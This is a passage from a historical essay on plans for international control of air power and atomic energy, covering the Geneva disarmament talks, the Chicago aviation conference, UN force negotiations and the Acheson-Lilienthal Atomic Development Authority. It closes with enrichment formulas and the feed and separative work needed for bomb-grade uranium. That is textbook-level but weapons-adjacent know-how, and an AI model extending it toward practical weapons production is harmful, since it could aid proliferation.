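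| July resolution, 1932 | Attacks on civilians; all bombing, once states agreed on supporting measures | No military aircraft | States | Regulation for all; an international regime for those over the limits |
| British draft, March 1933 | Bombing, except for police purposes in outlying regions; most military aeroplanes over three tons | Nothing | States | National ownership, with a League register and inspection |

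### Did the Air Ministry wreck the talks?

After the conference failed, several British critics blamed the air minister, Lord Londonderry. Noel Baker, who had been conference president Arthur Henderson's secretary at Geneva, wrote that Baldwin and Simon had wanted to accept the Hoover plan and propose abolishing all national air forces, but that Londonderry had defeated them.

The Air Ministry had a motive to oppose a ban on bombing. Policing the empire cheaply had helped the young RAF survive the budget cuts of the 1920s, and this policing depended on bombing rebellious tribes, or threatening to, in Iraq, Aden and on India's north-west frontier. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* identifies this role as the ministry's main argument against a ban. The Air League made the same argument in a memorandum sent to every MP in late 1932.

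Cabinet papers support part of Noel Baker's story. In May 1932 the Cabinet asked Simon to draft a proposal for abolishing military and naval aviation and restricting civil flying. Baldwin told a meeting of ministers on 6 June that the idea was his own. Four other ministers supported it, including the heads of the War Office and the Admiralty. Londonderry opposed it and warned that long discussions would leave the RAF under a "kind of suspended death sentence". A month later Baldwin announced the much milder policy of weight limits and a qualified ban.

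But Londonderry had allies. The Government of India wanted to remain free to bomb targets other than open towns, and Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister for India, doubted that the other great powers would give up their air forces. South Africa wanted to keep a squadron for policing, and Canada disliked the idea of controlling civil aviation. Simon described his own draft as a way of testing opinion. Scovill concludes that Londonderry only said in public what much of the government believed. This is too generous to Londonderry, because many ministers backed abolition on 6 June, but he did not overrule them alone, and the prime minister could have replaced him.

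The police exception is also a weak explanation for the failure. Simon suggested it to the Cabinet in January 1933, after Britain's ambassador in Baghdad had pleaded for an exemption for Iraq. French and American delegates had privately accepted a similar one the previous June, although the Americans later opposed it in public. Simon and Londonderry both proposed deleting it in November 1933, but Germany had already walked out, so nobody can know whether an earlier concession would have helped. According to Time, Henderson took a new bombing ban to Paris shortly before the General Commission's last session, with a police exception that covered Morocco as well as north-west India. The exception would have suited France, which had its own colonial wars, but the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, was not impressed.

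The Air Ministry may have kept Britain from making a bold proposal to the conference in the summer of 1932, when a bargain still had some chance. But other governments would have had to accept the proposal, which required agreeing on what to do about airliners.

### The airliner problem

The British Cabinet worried from the start that civil aircraft could be converted to military use. In January 1932 one of its committees warned that abolishing air forces would put Britain at a disadvantage, because several continental countries had larger civil fleets. In April Londonderry calculated that if Britain and France scrapped only their bombers, France would still have 1,021 other military aircraft and 269 civil ones, against Britain's 150 and 35. He thought the French aircraft could drop 210 tons of bombs on London in a day.

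France proposed internationalising the airlines because countries could use airliners in war. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) argued that even a limit on air forces depended on preventing this. British ministers had agreed that same month that the plan was impracticable, and the United States and Canada did not want it either.

This disagreement made total abolition very unlikely, but it is a less convincing reason for the failure to agree on anything. Under the British draft, states could have cut their air forces to 500 aircraft and opened their airliners to inspection while they kept arguing about who should own the airliners. The General Commission accepted that draft as the basis for its work. Germany's delegate, Rudolf Nadolny, even said that his country would go to all possible lengths to prevent the military use of civil aircraft.

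### Security, equality and the end of the talks

The conflict between France and Germany obstructed the modest plans as well as the ambitious ones. In June 1933 the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, demanded a trial period of three or four years before France made any serious cuts. The Otago Daily Times' *Disarmament Problem* (1933) adds that he wanted Britain and the United States to say in advance how they would respond if someone broke the treaty. British ministers had decided in April 1932 against any new commitments "in the name of security". This refusal probably did more damage than Britain's wish to bomb tribesmen, because it left France with no reason to accept German equality.

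Smaller states could do little to bring about international control. The League of Nations' *Thirty-First Meeting* (1933) records that Greece accepted a revised French plan "in all its parts" but was prepared to go only as far as the principal powers would.

In October 1933 Germany left both the conference and the League. The following month Simon tried to meet its demands with a plan under which Germany would build no military aircraft for two years. If the other powers had not agreed to abolish theirs by then, Germany could build 100 a year until it had 500, the same limit as the other great powers. Ministers decided not to negotiate over the details until the main powers had talked privately.

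Hitler probably would not have kept to such a timetable. That November, British intelligence estimated that Germany already had 234 military aircraft and had ordered enough to bring the total to 400 by the end of 1934. This weakens the case that a fairer offer in 1933 would have saved the talks, but a deal may still have been possible with the German governments of 1932, which had asked the other powers to give up military aviation rather than asking for Germany to be allowed it.

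The plans for international control of aircraft remained proposals. In *The Perils of Air Warfare*, Mumford (1934) complained that the Air Commission had not met since March 1933, although it had schemes from France, Spain and other governments to consider. In June 1934 the General Commission created four new committees, including one for air questions (Hansard, 1934). That July the British Cabinet approved 41½ new RAF squadrons.

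On 5 June 1935 the Liberal MP Geoffrey Mander asked whether the government would seek to recall the conference. He reminded the Commons that the air committee still had before it a plan to abolish military aviation, internationalise civil aviation and create an air police. Eden replied "No, Sir" (Hansard, 1935). He saw no use in resuming the talks until all the principal powers could take part. When Mander then asked about a conference on the proposed Western Air Pact, under which western European states would use their own air forces to defend one another, Eden answered that this was "not quite the same thing".

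## What happened to the plans for shared air power between 1943 and 1948?

The Second World War revived both ideas that governments had failed to agree on at Geneva, an international airline and an international air force. This time governments negotiated the two separately. Fifty-four states discussed airlines at Chicago in November 1944. The great powers left the air force to the new United Nations, where their officers argued about it until 1948.

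### A world airline at the Chicago Conference

Australia and New Zealand made the boldest proposal for civil aviation. Their ministers met in Canberra in January 1944. The press report *World Airlines Proposal* describes a plan, probably among the meeting's papers, for an international authority to run the major overseas airlines after the war. The two governments made it their joint policy, and Arthur Drakeford, the Australian air minister, presented it at Chicago. According to the press cable *International Authority Proposed*, he wanted the authority to own its aircraft, fly the main international routes on behalf of all nations, and form part of the new world security organisation.

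The plan covered only these trunk routes and, unlike Griffin's World Airways, would have left domestic airlines to national governments. That made it easier to accept but weaker as a disarmament measure, since a government could still have used its domestic airliners for military purposes.

The sponsors of the plan for an international operator knew before the Chicago conference that they would probably lose. *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), a September cable to New Zealand's prime minister later published by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and apparently China opposed the idea. Australia was already preparing a fallback plan. The Soviet Union then stayed away from the conference.

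The vote came in the second week, and Drakeford (1944) described it to his deputy prime minister in *Drakeford to Forde*. Brazil moved an amendment that endorsed international ownership as an objective but called it premature. Afghanistan and, to everyone's surprise, France spoke strongly for the original proposal. The committee passed the amendment on a voice vote, with several states dissenting. The French delegates then suggested internationalising at least one main route to convince the world that the idea was practical, but the chairman ruled this out of order. Drakeford claimed "very wide sympathy" for the plan, but he had reason to say so when reporting his own defeat, and the sympathetic states had not committed themselves to anything.

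The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), a New Zealand editorial, had argued the day before that the plan was already unworkable. At Dumbarton Oaks, the great powers had kept national sovereignty as the basis of the United Nations, and the editorial argued that they could not surrender it for airlines alone. The United States also had a commercial reason to object, because American factories had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft and American airlines therefore stood to gain the most from open competition. Grey River Argus' *No Global Control* (1944) reported that the American delegation had a popular mandate to accept only a technical and consultative body.

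### Routes, fares and the fifth freedom

The conference created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), but first it had to choose among three other plans for the new body's powers. ICAO's history of the conference describes them:

- **The United States** wanted an authority that would set technical rules and otherwise only advise.
- **Canada** wanted one that could allocate routes, review fares and decide how many flights each airline could run, but only according to fixed formulas.
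- **Britain** wanted the authority to have more discretion over all three.

The three delegations negotiated in private from 12 to 20 November. Their joint draft gave the authority no power to allocate routes, and let it set fares only if airlines ignored its recommendations and no state concerned objected. The delegations could not agree on the number of flights.

This dispute was over the "fifth freedom", an airline's right to pick up and set down passengers at intermediate points on a long route. For example, an American airline flying from New York to Cairo by way of London could sell seats from London to Cairo in competition with British airlines. Both governments wanted some limit on this, but Britain wanted to fix the number of flights in advance, while the United States wanted to let airlines add flights as their aircraft filled up.

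The conference found no formula for commercial rights that suited every case, so it put them into two optional treaties. The first let airlines fly over other members' territory and land to refuel, and 36 states had accepted it by June 1947. The second added the right to carry passengers and freight, including between foreign countries. It never had more than 17 parties, and the United States left in July 1947. Most governments negotiated routes in pairs instead, as Britain and the United States did at Bermuda in February 1946.

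### What ICAO can and cannot do

ICAO began work in April 1947, when the Chicago Convention took effect. It now has 193 member states and a governing Council of 36. Its main power is to write technical standards on matters like airworthiness and air traffic control, for which the delegates at Chicago had prepared 188 pages of recommendations. The Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of members disapprove. A government that does not comply must tell ICAO how its rules differ. Standards can therefore spread without a new treaty, but a state can still opt out of one.

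ICAO also audits how well governments supervise safety. Its Council can rule on disputes about the convention, subject to appeal, and members have promised to close their airspace to any airline that defies a final ruling. But ICAO owns no airliners, awards no routes and sets no fares, and it cannot ground an aircraft itself. The convention retains a trace of the Australian and New Zealand plan, since it lets the Council suggest that states form joint organisations to operate air services.

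Governments accepted common technical rules far more readily than common ownership because the rules benefited them immediately. An airliner that lands abroad needs compatible radio procedures and a certificate that the other country recognises. A state that adopts such rules keeps its aircraft, its airlines and its right to refuse entry.

### National contingents or a single force

Support for an international air force grew again during the war, although its supporters had different aims. *Air Power for a United Nations* (Zaidi 2021) finds that American supporters included advocates of international law and a lobby that wanted to use the expanded wartime aviation industry for peacekeeping. British supporters hoped to police the world jointly with the Americans and to influence an integrated Europe.

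Supporters of shared air power also disagreed about who should own the aircraft. Spaight's *World Air Police* compared the options in June 1944. An American committee under the historian James Shotwell had recently recommended an integrated force owned by the international authority. Harold Balfour, a junior British air minister, preferred a quota system, in which each country would set aside part of its own forces and place it under central control in an emergency.

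Spaight predicted quotas because he could not see the United States or the Soviet Union accepting anything else. He also doubted that an integrated force would have good morale. Polish, Norwegian and Czech squadrons had fought superbly with the RAF, but as units of their own air forces. He conceded that neither kind of force could stop Britain, the United States or the Soviet Union, and that either would be useful only against a secondary power, such as a defeated Germany.

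The United Nations Charter adopted quotas, in the form of the national air contingents of Article 45. Under the text that the United Nations publishes, several steps have to come before the contingents can act:

1. Each member signs an agreement with the Security Council under Article 43, stating what forces it will provide, and ratifies it at home.
2. Within the limits of those agreements, the Council decides how strong and how ready the air contingents should be.
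3. The Council plans their joint use with its Military Staff Committee, which consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives.
4. The Council votes to use them, subject to the veto.

Noel Baker's air police would have replaced national air forces. Under Article 45 of the UN Charter, crews stay in their national air forces, and a state can keep any number of other warplanes.

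### Churchill's squadrons

In his "iron curtain" speech at Fulton, Missouri, on 5 March 1946, Winston Churchill proposed something between the two. Each country would assign some air squadrons to the United Nations. The squadrons would train at home but rotate between countries, and wear their national uniforms with different badges. The United Nations would direct them, although no squadron would have to act against its own country. The idea was an old one for Churchill. Holman notes that Churchill had suggested in 1929 that the drafters of the Covenant missed a chance to reserve air power to the League.

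In the same speech, Churchill said it would be "wrong and imprudent" to give the United Nations, while it was still in its infancy, the atomic knowledge that the United States, Britain and Canada shared. The two positions are consistent if the squadrons were a modest first step towards building confidence. But David Davies had insisted that an international force be stronger than any possible enemy, and Churchill's squadrons would have been weaker than any country with atomic bombs.

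### The Military Staff Committee's report

In February 1946 the Security Council asked the Military Staff Committee to study how to carry out Article 43. A year later the Council set a deadline, and on 30 April 1947 the committee submitted a report of 41 articles. All five delegations accepted 25 of the articles and disagreed about the other 16. *The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook, prints the report with the delegations' comments.

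The agreed articles already ruled out a single international force. The United Nations would draw on units that members normally maintained, and nobody would urge a country to enlarge its forces. These units would stay under national command until the Council called for them. Even then, each contingent would keep its own commander and discipline, and the commander could communicate directly with his government about anything. The permanent members would provide most of the forces at first. Countries that could not send troops could offer facilities or other assistance.

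The longest dispute concerned Article 11 of the report, on what the five permanent members should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted them to provide land, sea and air forces equal in strength and composition, unless the Council approved an exception. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country might send mainly aircraft and another mainly troops. The Soviet delegation objected that this would give some powers an advantage over others of equal status in the Council. The Americans replied that equal contributions would limit every part of the force to what the weakest of the five could provide.

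The numbers support the American reply. France estimated that the United Nations needed 1,275 aircraft and expected the five to supply three-quarters of its forces. An equal split would have required about 191 aircraft from each. The Chinese delegation itself said that the five could supply "practically no fraction" of the force on an equal basis. Still, the Soviet Union had reason to worry. If each country sent what it had most of, the United States and Britain would probably have supplied most of the long-range bombers and aircraft carriers. Without those, the United Nations could have done little far from Soviet borders.

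The delegations also disagreed about when to plan the air contingents. The Soviet Union wanted to conclude all the Article 43 agreements first and then choose which aircraft to keep at high readiness. The other four delegations wanted to consider Article 45 while deciding on air force contributions.

### Bases and withdrawal

The United States, Britain and China wanted countries to be free to station these forces anywhere they had a legal right to be. They also wanted each member to give a general guarantee that United Nations forces could use its available bases. The Soviet draft promised "assistance and facilities" but did not mention bases. It required the forces to stay inside their own countries' borders, except in former enemy states. France proposed a list of permitted locations, including some strategic territories under United Nations trusteeship.

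The Soviet Union wanted forces to return home within 30 to 90 days after an operation unless the Council decided otherwise. The other four permanent members wanted the Council to set the dates. Because of the veto, a permanent member could delay a withdrawal under the four's proposal by voting against every date, or force one under the Soviet proposal by vetoing any extension.

Each side was also protecting what it already had. Britain and the United States had bases around the world, while most Soviet troops abroad were in former enemy countries, and the Soviet draft exempted those countries. In August 1946 the Soviet Union had asked the Council to make members report their troops and bases in other non-enemy countries within two weeks. The Council voted seven to two, with two abstentions, against putting the request on its agenda.

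France and China wanted the right to take back their forces in a national emergency, and the other three opposed it. They counted an attempt to overthrow the government as an emergency, as well as a flood or a fire. Both were fighting wars at the time, France in Indochina and the Chinese government against the Communists. The British delegation objected that nobody could define an emergency precisely, so the clause would let countries evade their obligations.

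### The estimates of June 1947

The Security Council provisionally adopted the agreed articles in June 1947, some with altered wording. To help settle Article 11, it asked the Military Staff Committee how large the force should be. The delegations' replies of 30 June, which they called provisional, differed widely.

| Delegation | Bombers | Fighters | Other aircraft | Total aircraft | Army divisions |
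|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,250 | 2,250 | 300 | 3,800 | 20 |
| France | 775 | 300 | 200 | 1,275 | 16 |
| Britain, supported by China | 600 | 400 | 200 | 1,200 | 8–12 |
| Soviet Union | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The Soviet delegation refused to give figures until the Council had settled the general principles. All the estimates were higher than the 1,000 aircraft in Noel Baker's plan, and unlike his plan, they included hundreds of bombers.

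The American total was about three times the others, but size was probably not the main obstacle, since the French and British air estimates were almost identical and the Americans called theirs tentative. When the debate opened, Belgium's delegate had raised a more basic problem, complaining that the committee's proposals tended to neglect direct or indirect aggression by a great power. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed action against itself, however many aircraft the United Nations had.

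### Why the talks stopped

The Council ended its discussion on 15 July 1947 without agreeing on Article 11. It never discussed the other disputed articles.

The United States proposed a large force but was reluctant to lend much to it. Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway represented the US Army on the Military Staff Committee. His *Memorandum by the United States Army Representative* (Ridgway, 1947) recommended in September that the Army contribute only two divisions, a tenth of what the American delegation had suggested for the whole force. He explained that the Council could send these troops anywhere, and that the United States would then be unable to use them elsewhere even if its own interests required it. He also feared that a Russian commander would show "brutal disregard for the value of American lives". His memorandum concerned ground troops, but a government that lent its bombers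 would have faced the same loss of control.

The officers kept trying for another year. All five delegations had submitted estimates by the end of July 1947, and a subcommittee tried to reconcile them. Vasiliev then told the Council in *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman* (1948) that the committee could make no further progress until the Council resolved the disagreements over principles. The Council never resolved them, and no country has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

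Soviet-American distrust, which also affected the atomic negotiations, helps explain why none of the main military disputes ended in compromise. It explains much less about the Chicago negotiations, where the Soviet Union was absent and the hardest bargaining was between Britain and the United States. In both the military and Chicago negotiations, the strongest countries expected to do better with their own aircraft than with shared ones. The interwar campaigners had counted on fear of a knock-out blow to overcome this preference. By 1947 the countries with the most bombers probably trusted them more than a shared force whose use a rival could veto.

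### Forces lent case by case

In November 1950, during the Korean War, the General Assembly tried a looser arrangement. According to the United Nations, it recommended that members keep units in their own forces that they could promptly lend to the organisation if the Security Council or the Assembly asked for them. It also urged the Council to carry out Articles 43 and 45, but the Council did not consider the request. The Council had earlier recommended help in Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and the countries that sent troops had placed them under American command.

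Peacekeeping grew out of voluntary loans of this kind. The first armed peacekeeping force went to Egypt in 1956, after Britain, France and Israel invaded. Smaller countries volunteered the troops. An Article 43 force could have fought a government that refused to stop a war, but the peacekeepers needed Egypt's consent to be there, and they left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew it.

The United Nations came closest to having an air force in the Congo, where Sweden, Ethiopia and India began lending it jet fighters and light bombers in 1961. At the end of 1962, Swedish pilots attacked the airfields of the breakaway province of Katanga and destroyed much of its small air force on the ground, roughly as Noel Baker had wanted his air police to do. But the squadrons belonged to their own governments and went home when the mission no longer needed them.

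## How was the Atomic Development Authority meant to work?

The Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would have gone further than the United Nations' plans to borrow squadrons, because it would have taken the production of a weapon away from governments altogether. The five consultants who proposed it in March 1946 also wanted it to lease reactor fuel to countries in a form that was hard to turn into weapons.

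### From Bush's three stages to the consultants

In the autumn of 1945 the US government could not decide how to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb. Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, wanted to make Moscow a direct offer. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected the American monopoly to make Soviet diplomats more accommodating, but it did not when he met them in London that September. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* recounts that on 3 November, a week before talks with the British and Canadian prime ministers in Washington, Byrnes turned to Vannevar Bush for a policy.

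Bush suggested working through the United Nations in three stages:

1. All countries would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists.
2. They would exchange information on industrial uses, and the United Nations would set up an inspection system.
3. They would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that the United States would have converted its bombs to peaceful uses at the end. Byrnes wanted to know what to do with them until then. Bush and General Leslie Groves, whose Manhattan Project had built the bomb, tentatively answered in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (1945) that the country would keep making explosive material. At a suitable point in the talks, it would announce that it was storing the material as metal bars instead of assembling it into bombs, which inspectors could later confirm.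 The United States would lose only the ability to use that material without warning.

The three governments adopted the substance of Bush's plan in their declaration of 15 November. At a conference in Moscow in December, the Soviet Union agreed that a United Nations commission should proceed by stages, mainly in return for making the commission accountable to the Security Council on security matters.

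Byrnes then needed an American position for the commission, so on 7 January 1946 he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary. The other members were Bush, Groves, the Harvard president James Conant and the former War Department official John McCloy. The committee recruited the five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only physicist. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* credits him with leading the group to the idea of the ADA.

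Barnard and his four colleagues worked almost full-time for over seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They had at first expected only to list the options with their strengths and weaknesses, but they agreed on a plan. The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, without adopting it as policy.

### Why inspection of national plants would fail

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for a treaty under which countries would promise not to build bombs but keep their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors. With help from a Manhattan Project committee, they traced the material from ore to weapon and concluded that inspectors would have to watch every step on every route, because no check at a single point was reliable enough.

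The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting. An operator who planned to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible, and inspectors could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. An agency that only inspected would do no research, so it would fall behind the operators.

Barnard and his fellow consultants also doubted that such an agency could hire good people. Its staff would spend their careers auditing and looking for bad faith, and the consultants thought this work might attract the kind of man who had joined the squads that enforced Prohibition in the United States. They contrasted this with the airlines, which drew able young recruits because the industry was growing.

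Inspection would cause political trouble too. Inspectors would see industrial secrets and track where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Any bribe or threat, real or alleged, could turn into a dispute between governments.

The consultants' main objection was that national programmes would create the fears that inspectors were supposed to calm. Rich uranium deposits existed in fewer places than oil, so governments would compete for them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that this competition could itself produce "intolerable tensions". A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme, even if both had signed the treaty in good faith.

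International ownership would remove the lawful competition and make violations easier to recognise. Opening a mine or building a plutonium reactor or enrichment plant outside the ADA would be a "red light" in itself. The ADA would also keep up with the technology because its own engineers would be developing it.

The legal part of this argument is more convincing than the part about staff, because anyone who finds an unauthorised mine can see that it is a violation. The claim that scientists would have preferred working for the ADA was a guess by men, most of whom ran large technical organisations.

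But somebody would still have had to find the mine. The consultants believed that a secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to hide. This was reasonable in 1946, when enriching uranium took a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge, although they admitted that no law of nature required such huge plants. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, later made it possible to use much smaller plants and far less electricity. A hidden centrifuge plant would still have been illegal under the ADA, but much harder to detect.

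### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants did not want the ADA to control everything, so they had to decide which activities it would control. They thought a complete monopoly would irritate people until it lost their support, and that competition outside the ADA would protect its staff from "bureaucratic inbreeding".

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle changes. These problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though ore alone cannot explode. The report called an activity safe if, with only light supervision, it was physically unable to contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted.

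Much of the safe category relied on denaturing, which means mixing fissionable material with another isotope so that it can still fuel a reactor but is hard to use in a bomb.

| Activity | Who could do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | ADA only | Every bomb starts with uranium |
| Enriching uranium | ADA only | It can produce bomb material |
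| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | ADA only | They can produce bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | ADA only | Countries would compete if they did it themselves |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Anyone | They cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Running small reactors on denatured fuel, for research or to make isotopes | States and firms, under licence | They hold and produce too little material |
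| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | States and firms, under licence and with frequent visits | Turning the fuel into a few bombs would take two or three years |

The consultants admitted that the power reactors were a marginal case. These reactors would be large, producing between 100,000 and 1,000,000 kilowatts, but would contain no uranium or thorium that could turn into new fissionable material. Their fuel had to come from the ADA's own reactors, which would produce about a kilowatt for every kilowatt the licensed ones generated, so an international monopoly would have supplied about half the world's atomic power.

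Thorium was on the dangerous list because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, another bomb material. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) notes that this was still secret in 1946, so the consultants could not fully explain the rule to their readers.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move as the science changed, and proposed that the ADA keep reviewing it. It assumed that nobody would find a source of atomic energy that needed no uranium. It noted that the sun releases energy by combining light nuclei, but judged that nobody would reproduce this on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States did so, for an instant, when it tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. This mistake would have mattered less than it seems, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, and the ADA would have controlled the material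 for atomic bombs.

### From the mine to the reactor

The ADA's first job would have been to find the ore. Its geologists would survey the world continuously, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave them the right to return to any region when new knowledge justified it. The consultants hoped that geologists would gradually rule out large areas and so need less access.

Wherever the surveys found useful quantities of uranium or thorium, the ADA would own the deposit or control it through a lease. It would do all the mining, run the refineries and own the stockpiles. It would sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through normal commercial channels, and supply the few industries that already used uranium and thorium. It could leave a deposit unmined if the output would be too hard to audit.

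Next, the ADA would take over the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and build others like them. Unlike an outside inspector, it could choose enrichment methods and plant layouts that made theft easy to notice. Hanford's reactors ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of the ADA's early tasks would be to design reactors that could. It would then hand over the electricity, or just the steam, at the edge of the plant and let the host country decide how to use it.

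The ADA would also study how to make atomic weapons. The consultants thought it had to understand new kinds of bomb before anyone else did, so that it could tell which materials and activities had become dangerous. They did not discuss how to stop ADA scientists from taking this knowledge back to their home countries.

A government that wanted its own reactor would submit a design to the ADA, which would approve it or suggest improvements, then issue a licence and lease the government denatured fuel. The ADA would deal only with governments, which would deal with their own firms and universities. Power reactors would not be allowed to have openings for inserting uranium or thorium, and their builders might have to make the iron or lead parts impossible to remove. The consultants suggested letting countries bid for these reactors. Countries with little coal, oil or water power would presumably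 bid the most.

The lease would also give the ADA a right to enter the building. The consultants hoped its visitors would be engineers who came to help with the reactor and noticed any problems while there. They planned no large-scale inspection except to control raw materials. Wu reports that Conant and Groves thought the draft played down inspection too much. Lilienthal readily made changes, but the tone stayed negative.

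Secret plants were a harder problem, because the ADA would have no lease on them. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the court found the evidence sufficient, it could ask the government to let the ADA in. The consultants liked this procedure because it took little sovereignty from states, but it might not have worked for the same reason. They did not explain what would happen if the government refused.

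*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the ADA as a subsidiary agency of the United Nations with its own charter and international staff. A United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, would supervise it much as congressional committees supervise US government agencies. The consultants did not say whether a permanent member could veto decisions about the ADA.

### A plant in every major power

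The ADA could not have defended its plants. The consultants thought a United Nations guard might be useful, but only as a token, since any major power could overwhelm it. Noel Baker had planned to deal with the same danger by basing his air police in smaller countries. The consultants instead wanted to spread the dangerous plants and stockpiles among the major powers, so that if one country seized those on its soil, its rivals could do the same.

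*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that if a country seized the ADA's facilities, everyone would immediately see it as a sign of war. The country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome, and other countries could use that time to prepare, together or alone. To preserve this delay, the ADA would keep stocks of bomb-grade material as small as it sensibly could, and dilute or denature the rest.

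Security would come before economics in choosing which countries got a plant, and each host could then pick a site where the power was useful. This would have been a large change, since all the major plants were in the United States. The consultants acknowledged that other countries' only protection was American good intentions or secret programmes of their own.

The balance would have protected the major powers from one another. A small country without a plant would have depended on those powers to respond if its neighbour seized a plant. The plan would also have put enrichment plants and plutonium reactors in countries that had neither. If the ADA had collapsed, those countries would have been closer to a bomb, and the major powers would have begun an arms race from roughly equal positions. The consultants accepted this because they thought the American monopoly would end anyway.

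### What the United States would give up, and when

The first draft included almost nothing on how to get from the American monopoly to the ADA. According to Wu, Acheson's committee insisted on adding a section about the transition. Bush pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted enough detail to show "where the American people would come out" if another country cheated. The consultants worried that the section would make the plan look American and suggest distrust of the Soviet Union, but they wrote it because they expected someone else would if they did not.

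*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixes only one part of the order, which is that the ADA must first get control of raw materials. Acheson's covering letter sketches the rest:

| Point in the transition | What the ADA would be doing | What the United States would reveal | What it would hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Not yet in existence | Enough theory for others to judge the plan | Nothing |
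| Start of the ADA | Surveying and taking control of uranium and thorium | Most of the remaining science, and all it knew about raw materials | Control of its uranium supplies |
| Industrial production | Running reactors and enrichment plants | The practical know-how for these plants | Oak Ridge and Hanford |
| Explosives | Researching weapons | How to build a bomb | Control of weapons work, including Los Alamos |

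Governments would negotiate the dates and write them into the charter. The ADA might also have to certify that it controlled raw materials before it moved to the next stage.

Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one in five years. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the estimate. The committee had therefore probably overestimated how long the United States would have something valuable to trade, and a slow transition might still have been under way when the American monopoly ended.

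The consultants stressed that the United States would stay ahead throughout the transition, because its plants would remain on American soil even after it gave up ownership. If the plan broke down, it could take them back. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to distrust the early stages, when it would have to let foreign geologists survey its territory while the United States still had its plants and bombs.

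### Did denaturing work?

Denaturing made the ADA much easier to accept because it would let countries run their own power stations. Barnard and colleagues said that nobody then knew how to make an effective bomb from denatured material without first removing the added isotope. They warned that the isotope could be removed with a large effort, and that someone might eventually find a way to use the material as it was. They could not explain the details because of secrecy, and some readers concluded that denaturing would make atomic fuel harmless.

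Groves called together a group of Manhattan Project scientists to correct this. The Department of State's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) gives their statement of 9 April, which twelve of them signed. They said that a country would need plants broadly like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to remove the denaturant. Building the plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or perhaps only months if the plants already existed. For some materials, denaturing would only make a bomb much weaker. The scientists still expected denaturing to be useful as part of the wider plan, but said that it could not remove the danger by itself. Two of the consultants, Oppenheimer and Thomas, were among the signers.

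Later writers have been more critical. Wu found in 1972 that after 25 years no one had demonstrated the idea, and Zaidi and Dafoe call it technically impossible. Both judgements are more accurate for plutonium than for uranium.

Plutonium's natural denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Plutonium from ordinary power stations contains a lot of it and is called reactor-grade. But adding plutonium-240 does not make plutonium safe to hand out, because a weakened atomic bomb can still destroy the centre of a city, and a skilled designer can reduce the problem. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium it classed as reactor-grade. It has not published the exact mixture, which may have contained less plutonium-240 than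 the spent fuel of today's power stations.

Uranium-235 can be denatured by mixing it with uranium-238. Most of today's nuclear power stations run on such a mixture, low-enriched uranium, which usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Denaturing works in the sense that nobody can make a practical bomb from this fuel without enriching it further. But most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb has already been done by the time the fuel reaches the power station.

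### How much work is left in reactor fuel?

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The calculation starts with the amounts of feed (F), product (P) and waste (W), in kilograms, and the share of uranium-235 in each (f, p and w):

- F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)
- W = F − P
- Separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)
- V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is a value function that measures how far a mixture is from an even split between the two isotopes.

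To make 1 kilogram of uranium containing 90 per cent uranium-235, which is suitable for a bomb, a country needs 218 kilograms of natural uranium. This assumes that the natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3 per cent. The enrichment takes about 193 units of separative work (1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6).

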